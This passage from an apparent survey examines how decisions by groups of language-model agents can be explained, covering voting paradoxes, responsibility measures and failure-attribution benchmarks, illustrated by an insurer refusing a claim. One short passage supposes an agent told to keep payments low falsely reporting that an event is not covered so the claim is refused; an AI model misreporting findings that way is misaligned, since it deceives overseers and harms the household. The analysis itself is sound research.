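Some of these obstacles are ordinary engineering problems. If every log entry carries a claim number, most of the overlapping runs can be separated. Engineers can also compare different kinds of explanation on a common measure by rerunning the system with a changed reading of the photograph, then with a changed database call, and counting how often the refusal disappears in each case. Delayed errors are harder to deal with, because a rerun from step $t$ has to repeat everything that follows, and language models don't always give the same output twice. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the field needs new frameworks for whole systems. They show that explanations of each component can't simply be added together, but those explanations might still be useful to a method that also traced the connections between components.

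In *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) propose explaining group failures with tools for tracing computation inside one model. They argue that these failures come from information flowing between agents, so examining each agent in isolation cannot explain them. In their invented example, two agents discuss whether to exclude a group of people from a forum and drift into doing so. The cause is an attention head, a component that moves information between words, which copies the other agent's last harmful word. Suppressing that copying stops the drift. The idea is sensible because one agent's message becomes part of the next agent's input, where researchers can trace its effects. However, the paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment.

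### Size and computation

The rule for two flags fits in a table with four rows. If ten agents can each take five actions, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ possible joint actions, but only 50 actions to cover when describing the agents separately. If the agents act twice, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of joint actions, too many for anyone to read in a table or test row by row.

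A long table can still have a short description. If one of the five actions is a vote to refuse, the rule "refuse when at least six agents vote to refuse" determines the outcome in all 9,765,625 rows. The size of the table is a concern only when the rule can't be shortened in this way.

Even a rule as simple as a vote can make explanations hard to compute. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied ensembles, which are sets of models that all receive the same input and vote on the answer. They count a model as interpretable if a program can compute explanations of its decisions efficiently, whether or not a person could understand those explanations. They consider five kinds of explanation, including the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision and a "sufficient reason", which is a set of facts about the input that guarantees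 the decision whatever the other facts are.

A program can quickly find the smallest change for a single decision tree or a single linear model. A linear model adds up points for each fact and compares the total with a threshold. For an ensemble of either type, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the input grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard even when each member is tiny, so the difficulty comes from the voting, not the complexity of the members.

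Two linear models can be hard to explain as a group even when each is trivial to explain alone. Suppose one model approves claims that score at least 100 points, another approves claims that score at most 100, and the insurer pays only if both approve. Together they approve only claims that score exactly 100. To tell a refused household the smallest change that would have led to payment, a program has to find a combination of facts whose points add up to exactly 100. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard hard problem that Bassan and colleagues use in their proof for two models. A computer can solve it easily when the point values are small whole numbers, but it becomes hard when there are many facts and point values with very many digits.

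The result is narrower than the paper's title might suggest:

- It concerns the worst case and exact explanations, and it assumes, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP. Approximate explanations of typical decisions may be much easier.
- The hardness proof with two linear models covers finding the smallest change and checking a sufficient reason. For finding the smallest sufficient reason, the proof uses five models. Shapley values can already be hard to compute for a single linear model.
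- A small, fixed number of decision trees stays manageable for most kinds of explanation. The work grows roughly as $m^k$ for $k$ trees with $m$ end points each. Three trees with 100 end points give a million combinations, and ten give $10^{20}$.
- For neural networks there is no gap between one model and an ensemble. A program can quickly rewrite a vote among networks as one larger network, and explaining a single network is already hard in the worst case.

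The last condition matters most here because today's agents run on neural networks, so the theorem doesn't show that a group of language models belongs to a harder class than one language model. It also assumes a single vote on a shared input, while the insurer's agents see different things and may answer one another. Some of the hardness still applies to interacting agents, because agents that may exchange messages can also ignore them and simply vote. A method that could explain every interacting group would therefore have to handle every voting group too. If P ≠ NP, this rules out a fast, exact method for all possible groups, but we can infer little from it about the particular system that an insurer bought.

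### When the accounts nearly add up

Many complex systems are much easier to explain than the worst case. The economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the best-known reason, which he called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, interactions within each part are much stronger than interactions between parts. His example is heat in an insulated building. Temperatures within a room even out quickly, while heat leaks slowly through the walls. Over a short period, one can study each room as if the others didn't exist. Over a longer period, the other rooms matter, but only through something like their average temperature.

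Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already worked out the mathematics. In a simple form, the state of the whole system changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = (W + \varepsilon C)\,x_t,$$

where $W$ contains the influences within each part, $C$ the influences between parts, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, separate accounts of the parts describe the whole exactly. If it is small, they are nearly right in the short run, and one extra variable for each part is enough to describe how the parts affect one another in the long run.

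The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Simon describes this pattern as very common in social systems and clearest in formal organisations. An orchestrator with subordinates follows much the same pattern. If the insurer's cover agent does a lot of work on the contract but returns only one of three fixed findings, that work affects the rest of the system only through the finding. Riedl's guessing groups also fit in part, since each agent learned only "too high" or "too low" about the others.

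The mathematics assumes that effects are proportional to causes, which is roughly true of heat flow. *Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that when small differences can have large consequences, it may be impossible to separate the influences of connected parts. Language models can behave this way. Omitting one phrase from the intake agent's summary could change "covered" to "cause unclear".

The two flags show a different gap in Simon's reply. Those agents never interact, so the system is perfectly decomposable, but neither agent's account alone explains the hold. Near-decomposability makes it safe to study each agent separately, but it doesn't guarantee that the outcome is a simple sum of what the agents did. The final rule must also be roughly additive, so that a doubt from one agent always pushes the decision in the same direction, by a similar amount, whatever the others found.

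Agents can also influence each other strongly while communicating very little. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for intermediate results. Each agent's instructions described the store as its own, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Two of the agents each had half of one problem. In one run, one agent had to add the digits of 861298, the other had to add the digits of 659838, and both had to report the product of the two sums. Neither could see the other's number. The first saved 34 and the second saved 39. Each then checked the store again, found the other's sum and submitted 1,326.

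Each agent's only useful contact with the other was a single reading, but their joint success depended on it. When the researchers gave each agent a private store, the number of runs in which both agents succeeded fell from 49 out of 50 to none. In an independently built version, it fell from 47 to none. The contact depended on a clause in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, agents running on GPT-6 Astra read another agent's entry in 1 run out of 50, compared with all 50 when it was included.

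The entries in the store carried no author, so the first agent's record contains a 39 that the agent never calculated, with no sign of its source. A log of all the agents' steps in time order shows that the second agent wrote it about a minute earlier. The joint answer can then be explained as two sums, two readings and a multiplication. Connections in the merged log still need checking. One of the other two agents read a value that its neighbour had saved under the same name, noted that it was wrong and submitted its own correct answer. Anyone who counted that reading as an influence would have wrongly concluded that the two agents made a joint decision.

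## Whether a group of agents has reasons of its own

If the insurer has a complete, checked log and knows the rule that turns its agents' findings into a decision, it can tell the household how the refusal came about. But the household asked for a reason, and a group can reach a decision without any reason that most of its members share.

In this version of the claim, three agents each examine the whole file. The contract requires the insurer to pay if the event is covered and the documents are genuine, and to refuse otherwise. Each agent judges whether each condition is met and draws the conclusion that follows, and the majority decides.

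| | Is the event covered? | Are the documents genuine? | Should the insurer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The system refuses the claim by two votes to one. The contract allows refusal only if the event wasn't covered or the documents weren't genuine. But two of the three agents found that the event was covered, and two found that the documents were genuine, so the system can't give either reason in its letter to the household. Each agent reasoned correctly from its own findings, yet the majority results in the bottom row contradict the contract.

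As with the two flags, reruns can still show the household what would have changed the outcome, such as an invoice that satisfied agent 2 or evidence about the storm that satisfied agent 3. But the insurer lacks a reason it could defend as its own, for instance to an ombudsman who asks which condition the claim failed.

Adding conditions can sharpen the conflict, as a workplace example in *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows. Suppose the contract also requires prompt reporting, and each of the three agents doubts a different condition. All three then vote to refuse payment, although each condition has majority support.

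### An impossibility theorem

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the problem in 1986, in courts with several judges, and List and Pettit take their first example from them. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, which requires both a valid contract and a breach of it. Their votes follow the pattern in the table, so a majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, but only one judge finds the defendant liable. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and the general version is called the discursive dilemma. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier forms of the problem to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

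Replacing majority voting with some other rule doesn't necessarily help. List and Pettit considered every procedure that turns the yes-or-no judgements of two or more members into judgements of the group. The questions must include two independent claims and whether both are true. They set three conditions for the procedure:

- It works for any combination of judgements, as long as each member's own judgements are rational (universal domain).
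- It gives every member equal weight (anonymity).
- It decides each proposition only by who accepts that proposition, and uses the same rule for all of them (systematicity).

The group's judgements must also be rational. For every proposition, the group must accept either the proposition or its negation, but not both. It must also accept whatever follows from the propositions it has accepted. The theorem is that no procedure can meet all these requirements.

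The table is enough to prove this for three agents. "The event is covered", "the documents are genuine" and "the two conditions are not both met" have two supporters each, so a procedure that treats all members and propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting the third statement means accepting that both conditions are met, and therefore that the event is covered, which the group has also rejected. The proof extends to larger odd groups by adding agents in pairs, one that accepts both conditions and one that rejects both, which gives each statement one more supporter. In even groups, a tie over whether both conditions are met leads to a contradiction in fewer steps.

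A judgement here is only a recorded yes or no, so the theorem applies to language models whether or not they believe anything. It doesn't apply to degrees of confidence. If the insurer counts each yes as 1 and each no as 0 and averages them, it gets a probability of 2/3 that the event is covered, 2/3 that the documents are genuine and 1/3 that both are true. These numbers are consistent, and the insurer could even refuse the claim on the ground that each condition probably holds but both together probably don't. The household still couldn't point to a condition it had failed.

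### The ways out and what they cost

According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), most systems in which language models solve a problem together use a majority vote, a judge or consensus to decide. Each way of avoiding the dilemma involves a different trade-off.

If the three agents vote only on the two conditions and software derives the decision, the insurer pays. This gives up systematicity, because the agents' views on payment no longer count. In return, every refusal comes with a condition that a majority found unmet. The insurer can also end up paying a claim that every agent would refuse, as it would in the example with three conditions. Someone must also decide which questions are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about this. An insurance contract mostly settles this by listing the conditions, but many tasks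 for groups of agents come with no such list.

Counting only the votes on payment produces a refusal but no group reason. This kind of vote counting can also discard information. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) studied panels of language models that judged whether evidence supported a claim, and each judge could answer that the evidence conflicted. The panels sometimes gave a one-sided verdict on conflicting evidence, and in almost half of these cases a single judge had reported the conflict but the others outvoted it. When the rule was changed so that the panel gave a one-sided verdict only if no judge reported a conflict, it recognised 89.3% of the conflicting cases. However, its accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence was 67%, compared with 78% for direct judging without that rule.

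The insurer could also require more agreement. List and Pettit report that a group voting on $k$ propositions never contradicts itself if it accepts only those supported by more than $(k-1)/k$ of its members. With three propositions and three agents, all three must agree, so the group in the table would reach no view on any proposition. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a looser version, in which three or four models from different families vote and the share that agree indicates when the panel should abstain. An insurer could send the claims on which the panel abstains to a person, which would take staff time. Unanimous panels can also be confidently wrong when the models share a misconception.

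Debate might bring the agents' views close enough together to avoid the conflict. With an odd number of members, majority voting avoids it if they can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The middle member then agrees with the majority on everything, so its reasons can serve as the group's. The agents in the table can't be lined up this way, because agents 2 and 3 would have to be at opposite ends, and agent 1 would also have to be at an end, as the only one in favour of payment.

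Agents may change their views during a debate until they line up, but this isn't always a good sign. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that models that have similar training and influence one another can converge on the same wrong answer for similar reasons. Voting on the arguments instead of the answers doesn't solve the problem either. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) proved in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* that when a group votes separately on whether to accept each argument, its combined verdicts can be incoherent.

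Finally, one agent can decide. If agent 2 decides, the refusal has a clear reason, that the documents aren't genuine, but both other agents reject it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees* proposes using authority more carefully, by finding the points where the agents' reasoning diverges and examining the evidence there instead of counting votes. For this claim, an auditor would have to rule on both the cover and the documents. The insurer would then have a reason for its decision, but that reason would be the auditor's and would be only as reliable as the audit.

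### When an orchestrator writes the reasons

In many designs, another language model merges all the agents' outputs into one result. *Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a way to make decisions explainable. Several models receive the same prompt and answer without seeing one another's work, and the system keeps every answer word for word. A reasoning agent, the "sole decision authority", then compares the answers, discards outliers and unsupported claims, and writes the final result. The researchers have used the design for news podcasts, dental images and psychiatric diagnosis, among other things.

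The original answers are worth keeping because an auditor could use them to rebuild the table and discover that a majority had accepted each condition. But a record of the disagreement doesn't explain how the reasoning agent resolved it. Bandara and colleagues want the final result to build on the points where models agree, but that instruction gives no clear answer for this claim, because two agents agree on the cover, two on the documents and two on refusing.

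Whether the orchestrator's summary is the reason for the decision depends on what made the decision. If software counts the votes and an agent then writes the letter, the letter can't be the reason, because the decision came first, but it can still report the votes accurately. If the orchestrator weighs the findings and decides, its reasoning may be the reason. The insurer then has the familiar problem that a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer.

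A multi-agent system can easily separate a decision from its reasons. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) uses prompts that instruct a representative agent to turn the other agents' answers into a "single, coherent conclusion", and for some multiple-choice tasks they also instruct it not to explain the reason. This is fine for a multiple-choice test, but an insurer that used the same prompts and later asked for an explanation would get one written after the decision was made.

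To test for this, the insurer could give the orchestrator the same three sets of findings with the opposite result and ask it for a letter. If it justifies a payment as fluently as it justified the refusal, neither letter is evidence of why the system reached its decision. The insurer could also rerun the system without the doubt cited in the letter. A letter that gives doubt about the documents as the reason would pass this test, because the system pays if agent 2 has no doubt about them. But the letter would still mislead the household by implying that the insurer as a whole distrusted the documents, and by omitting agent 3's doubt about the cover, which mattered just as much.

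Merging the agents' reasoning step by step has a similar weakness. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) combines the steps of many model-written solutions and counts how many solutions contain each step. In one medical case, the method correctly diagnosed a baby with gastroschisis, but six of the solutions included a step that misidentified the defect as an omphalocele, a different condition. A reader of the merged explanation would find a well-supported step that contradicts the conclusion.

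One remedy is to let the agents correct the summary. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a design in which agents represent individual lawmakers and a mediator drafts their collective position. The agents then identify what the draft should keep, add or correct. At the insurer, agent 3 could object that the letter ignores its doubt about the cover. Including that objection would make the letter more complete, but the agents' approval would show only that the letter represents their views, not that it describes what decided the claim.

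### Group agents or shorthand

Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have reasons of its own. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) argued that some organised groups are agents with their own beliefs and goals. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sums up the case in two premises. The first is that we can't make sense of what firms, courts and states do without treating them as agents. The second is that if we need to attribute a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. To count as an agent on this view, a group needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, and neither do workers on strike, even though the workers act together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests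 that groups of AI agents, such as fully automated corporations, might qualify.

The theorem supports this position because a group that stays consistent can't always take its judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that question. It may even reach a judgement that no member shares, such as deciding to pay a claim that all three agents would refuse.

Opponents accept the theorem but not the conclusion List and Pettit draw from it. Flanagan (2017) argues in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* that their case depends on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. Moen (2023) argues from parsimony that we should attribute no more of a mind to a group than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' judgements and the rule that combines them are enough to understand that behaviour, talk of the group's reasons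 is only shorthand.

Strategic voting makes the shorthand view more attractive. Suppose the agents vote on the two conditions, and agent 2 has instructions to keep payments low. It can get the claim refused by falsely reporting that the event isn't covered. The system then refuses the claim on that ground, although two of the three agents had concluded that the event was covered. Understanding this refusal requires looking at agent 2's instructions, and treating the group as a single reasoner would hide them.

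The question can be partly empirical. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, count a group as an agent if treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. They then modelled each country as a single agent that maximises

$$U_c = A_c q_c - B_c q_c^2 - D_c Q_W^2,$$

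where $q_c$ is the country's own pollution, $Q_W$ is the world total, and $A_c$, $B_c$ and $D_c$ describe the country's preferences. Next, they changed what individual citizens wanted and checked whether the model predicted the new pollution levels. When countries adopted the median vote, the model's error was 88.6% smaller than that of a baseline that ignored the changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. In this simulation, then, whether it helped to speak of what a country wanted depended on how the country voted.

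This is a proof of concept with simple, invented preferences, and predicting a group's behaviour isn't the same as finding its reasons. But the insurer could run a similar check by describing its system as a single agent that pays whenever it finds the event covered and the documents genuine, then measuring how often that description predicts the decision correctly. The prediction is wrong for the claim in the table.

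If groups can have reasons of their own, a valid explanation may cite the group's judgement, provided that this judgement determines the system's decisions. A system that votes on the conditions can meet this standard, but the system in the table can't, because its majority judgements contradict one another. If group reasons are only shorthand, a valid explanation gives the members' reasons and the voting rule. In this case, agent 2 doubted the documents, agent 3 doubted the cover, and the system pays only if at least two agents vote in favour. A letter that cites only the documents is not a valid explanation on either view. An insurer that wants to give a single honest ground for each refusal therefore has to choose its voting procedure before the claim arrives.

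## Tracing a joint failure to an agent and a step

Suppose the insurer has chosen a voting procedure, refuses a claim, and later finds it should have paid. Its engineers want to know which agent went wrong and at which step, so they can fix the problem. Researchers call this failure attribution. It requires less than a full explanation of the group's decision, and it's easier to test because researchers can compare a method's answer with the judgment of experts who read the same log. But it assumes that each failure traces to one agent and one step, which can be false even for a vote among three agents.

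### When no single vote made the difference

The usual test for a cause, in courts and engineering, is the but-for test. An agent's action caused the refusal if the system would not have refused without it. When three agents vote 2 to 1 to refuse, each of the two votes for refusal passes the test. When they vote 3 to 0, none does, because the system would still have refused if any one agent had voted differently. Under this test, then, no agent's vote counts as a cause when all three make the same mistake.

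Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), solve this by applying the test under imagined changes. A vote is a cause if it would have decided the outcome after some changes to the other votes. The vote's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of changes that makes it decisive. At 3 to 0, one other agent must switch before a given vote decides the matter, so $k = 1$ and each agent's degree is 1/2. At 2 to 1, nothing has to change, so $k = 0$ and each agent in the majority has a degree of 1. The agent that voted to pay has 0. In an election won 11 to 0, five other voters must switch first, so each voter has 1/6.

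These degrees measure how close each action came to being decisive. They total 3/2 for the unanimous refusal and 2 for the divided one, rather than 1, so nobody could use them as shares of a compensation bill.

The but-for test also fails when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Suppose the cover agent and the documents agent work at the same time, either can refuse a claim, and the first refusal closes the file. The cover agent refuses at 10:00, and the documents agent would have refused at 10:01. Under the test, the cover agent is not a cause, because the claim would have failed anyway. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock hits it first. Their definition requires a cause to have worked through events that actually happened, so it would give the cover agent a degree of responsibility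 of 1/2 and the documents agent 0. To get this result, the insurer needs a record of which refusal came first. If its log shows only that both agents were going to refuse, both count as causes.

Responsibility in this sense ignores what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew before it acted. In a firing squad of ten, suppose only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the loaded rifle is fully responsible for the death and the others are not responsible at all, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A cover agent could likewise be fully responsible for a refusal but hardly to blame, if the summary it received gave no hint that refusing would be wrong. Neither number is enough to determine moral responsibility, because the definitions leave out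 the agent's intentions and the other options it had.

Richard Wright's NESS test, from legal theory, also handles the unanimous vote. Under this test, an action is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In a 3 to 0 vote to refuse, any two votes are sufficient and each is necessary within its pair, so all three count as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with the definition above and reviews a refinement based on what is normal. Engineers often use norms this way already, suspecting an agent that ignored its instructions before one that followed them.

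### Dividing one refusal among three agents

The Shapley value, which SHAP uses to divide one model's output among its inputs, can also divide a group's result among its agents. Each agent's share is the change in the result when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. When the result is a refusal, the calculation can treat any agent that hasn't yet joined as approving the payment.

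In the 3 to 0 vote, the second agent to join turns a payment into a refusal. Each agent is second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. If the claim instead passes along a chain of three agents, any one of which can release the payment, a refusal needs all three. The last agent to join then changes the outcome, and each agent is last in two of the six orders, so each again gets 1/3.

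| | But-for causes | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 3 to 0 | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Majority vote, 2 to 1 | Both votes to refuse | 1, 1 and 0 | 1/2, 1/2 and 0 |
| Chain that needs all three | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each |

An engineer who wants to prevent the refusal needs to know whether her case is in the first row or the last. In the chain, repairing any one agent is enough, but after a 3 to 0 vote she has to repair two. The Shapley value is the same in both cases. It is more useful for dividing a cost among the companies that supplied the agents, because the shares always add up to the total.

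Zhu and colleagues' objection about subgroups that can't run also applies to the Shapley value in a pipeline. If the intake agent feeds the cover agent and the cover agent feeds the documents agent, only three of the seven possible subgroups work: the intake agent alone, the intake and cover agents together, and all three. The agents can then join in only one order, so the Shapley value would assign the entire refusal to the documents agent because it joins last.

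Engineers can avoid this by replacing the missing agents with stand-ins, but each agent's share depends on which stand-ins they choose. Suppose the intake agent's summary omitted the neighbour's burst pipe. If a stand-in forwards the household's whole letter, the system might pay, so the intake agent looks like a major cause of the refusal. If the stand-in forwards a blank page, the system would probably refuse anyway, so the intake agent's share is smaller.

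Real agents also act many times, and each sees only part of the situation. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) extended definitions of cause and responsibility to such settings in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that a measure of responsibility should account for how agents' actions depend on one another and for an agent's ability to manipulate its own degree of responsibility.

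### The decisive error

Researchers who test failure attribution on language models mostly use a simpler idea. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write $Z(\tau) = 1$ if a run $\tau$ fails and $Z(\tau) = 0$ if it succeeds. They then imagine replacing agent $i$'s mistaken action at step $t$ with a correct one, which gives a modified run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

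$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts as the decisive error. This method applies the but-for test to the steps of a log, so it has the same problem with votes.

The definition also depends on what happens after the corrected step, and researchers differ on this. Suppose three agents vote in turn, without seeing one another's votes, and all three wrongly vote to refuse.

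In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the actions after step $t$ are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the first vote also corrects the other two, so the first vote is the decisive error. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) instead correct one step and let the rest of the run unfold. The other two agents would still refuse, so there is no decisive error. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. That is the second vote, because the third could no longer get the claim approved.

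*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for failures that no single correction would prevent. The rule selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In this vote, all three steps tie.

Such differences can also shift responsibility from one agent to another in ordinary runs. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier because the run could have recovered until then. Zhang and colleagues' rule would normally identify the invention as the decisive error.

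### The first benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for this task, from 184 logs of failed runs. The systems had tried to answer real-world questions that required, for example, searching the web or reading files. In 126 of the logs, a program called CaptainAgent had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people designed by hand. The logs from CaptainAgent's teams have at most 10 steps, while those from Magentic-One have up to 130.

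Three experts labelled the logs with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason. This took them about 84 hours in total, partly because they had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed information or the site didn't contain it. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these cases by discussion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same agents and steps in three ways: reading the whole log at once, judging one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once worked best for agents, with 53.5% correct on average. Judging one step at a time worked best for steps, with 14.2%. Random guessing would find the agent in 29% of the generated teams' logs and 12% of Magentic-One's, and the step in 19% and 4%, respectively. Reading the whole log at once was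 worse than guessing at finding steps in the generated teams' logs.

The methods did much better when the exact step didn't matter. Reading the whole log placed the error within five steps in 43% of Magentic-One's logs, although accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero in the longest logs. All three methods also correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often. An engineer could therefore use a collection of failures to learn which agent to repair first, even if the method usually gets the step wrong in individual cases. That helps the insurer improve its system but not answer a household's question about its own claim.

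### What full records and newer methods add

Part of the difficulty came from the logs. Chen and colleagues point out that Who&When records what each agent produced but not everything it received. They judged that in at least 21% of the 184 cases, developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure from outputs alone. The insurer would face the same problem if it kept the cover agent's finding but not the summary it was based on. Its engineers wouldn't know whether the agent had reasoned badly or reasoned well from a bad summary.

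Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a single programming agent whose modules they treat as separate components. Each record includes every component's full input, its instructions and tools, and the design of the system. They gave a language-model agent these records to search, along with the correct answer to the original task. It found the responsible component in 65.9% of runs and the decisive step in 30.3%. When the records contained only the components' outputs, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Most of the drop for steps came from removing the inputs.

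Letting the agent rerun parts of the failed system raised its accuracy at identifying the responsible step only to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers in 220 runs. This is a disappointing gain for the procedure closest to a but-for test. However, the agent reran the system only from steps it already suspected, so reruns couldn't help if the responsible step wasn't among them.

Early errors are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 52% for errors in the last third of the run and only 8% for those in the first third. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the delay before a bad plan has visible effects.

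Several newer methods try to trace failures to such early errors. Liao and colleagues' method works backwards from the visible failure to identify which earlier steps supplied the information used at each later one. It then goes forwards through those steps and marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. These searches leave at most four candidates, and a language model judges which correction would have saved the run. With GPT-4o and without the correct answers, the method found the responsible step in 32.8% of Magentic-One's logs in Who&When and 50.0% of the generated teams' logs.

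Most of the method's accuracy came from tracing how errors spread. Without that tracing, its accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure fell to 1.7% for Magentic-One and 13.5% for the generated teams. But its lead over the best earlier method was small. On Magentic-One's logs, the lead was 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58.

Wang and colleagues also build a graph of dependencies. They connect two steps only if a language model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. They report gains of up to 8.27% in finding the responsible step on Who&When. Neither method reruns the system. Both rely on a model's prediction of what would have happened, so a wrong prediction about the other agents can make a step look decisive when it wasn't.

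Newer models also do better than older ones, even without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several models a plain prompt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the faulty step in 35.7% of Magentic-One's logs and 50.8% of the generated teams' logs, about the same as Liao and colleagues' method with the much older GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 Magentic-One logs and 63 generated-team logs. Newer models may also have seen the answers in training, since Who&When has been public since 2025.

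Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on smaller models to pick out the failing step. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found 14.3% of the failing steps in the generated teams' logs, while the probe found 47.6%. They conclude that models contain information about failures that doesn't appear in their answers. This is plausible, but the probe learned from labelled logs, so it may partly have learned where experts tend to place the error.

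The highest figure comes from *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which trained a network for this task to combine each step with the steps around it and the record of the agent that took it. The network found 81.0% of the agents and 63.3% of the steps at fault in TracerTraj, a dataset labelled by software. Researchers planted some of the dataset's errors, so the location of those errors is known. That alone doesn't make the task easy, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro found only 32.7% of the steps in the same data. The trained network's advantage may be smaller on logs from systems unlike those it learned from.

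| Method | Test data | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: best of three prompts, GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One | 53% | 9% |
| Same | Who&When, generated teams | 51% | 17% |
| Liao and colleagues: error propagation, GPT-4o | Who&When, Magentic-One | 74% | 33% |
| Same | Who&When, generated teams | 67% | 50% |
| Zheng and colleagues: plain prompt, Claude Opus 5 | Part of Who&When, Magentic-One | 82% | 36% |
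| Same | Part of Who&When, generated teams | 67% | 51% |
| Chen and colleagues: full records and reruns, correct answer given | TraceElephant | 67% | 33% |
| Jiang and colleagues: trained model | TracerTraj | 81% | 63% |

### When the experts disagree

A low score shows that a method disagrees with the labels, which is a fault only if the labels are right. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct label. The researchers collected 289 logs, again from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, and hired three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI. Each expert reviewed every log independently, marked every step that contributed to the failure, and wrote what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours.

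All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two experts marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. Two analysts in a case described by In and colleagues place the error at different steps because one thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while the other considers it fine to start by writing code. A more detailed log wouldn't settle this, because the analysts agree about what happened but disagree about what the agents should have done.

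This is a serious problem for the decisive error, because its definition replaces a mistaken action with a "correct" one, which requires a standard of correctness. If the insurer's cover agent returns "cause unclear" and the system wrongly refuses the claim, one expert may say that the cover agent should have asked the household for more information. Another may say that it reported its doubt properly and that the orchestrator should have asked. Both answers are reasonable unless the insurer has decided whose job it was to ask.

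In and colleagues also replaced the score. They ran each language model three times on a log, ranked the steps by how many runs marked them, and compared this ranking with one based on the experts' votes. One version of their measure looks at the top five steps and computes

$$\text{nDCG@5} = \frac{1}{D^*}\sum_{r=1}^{5} \frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

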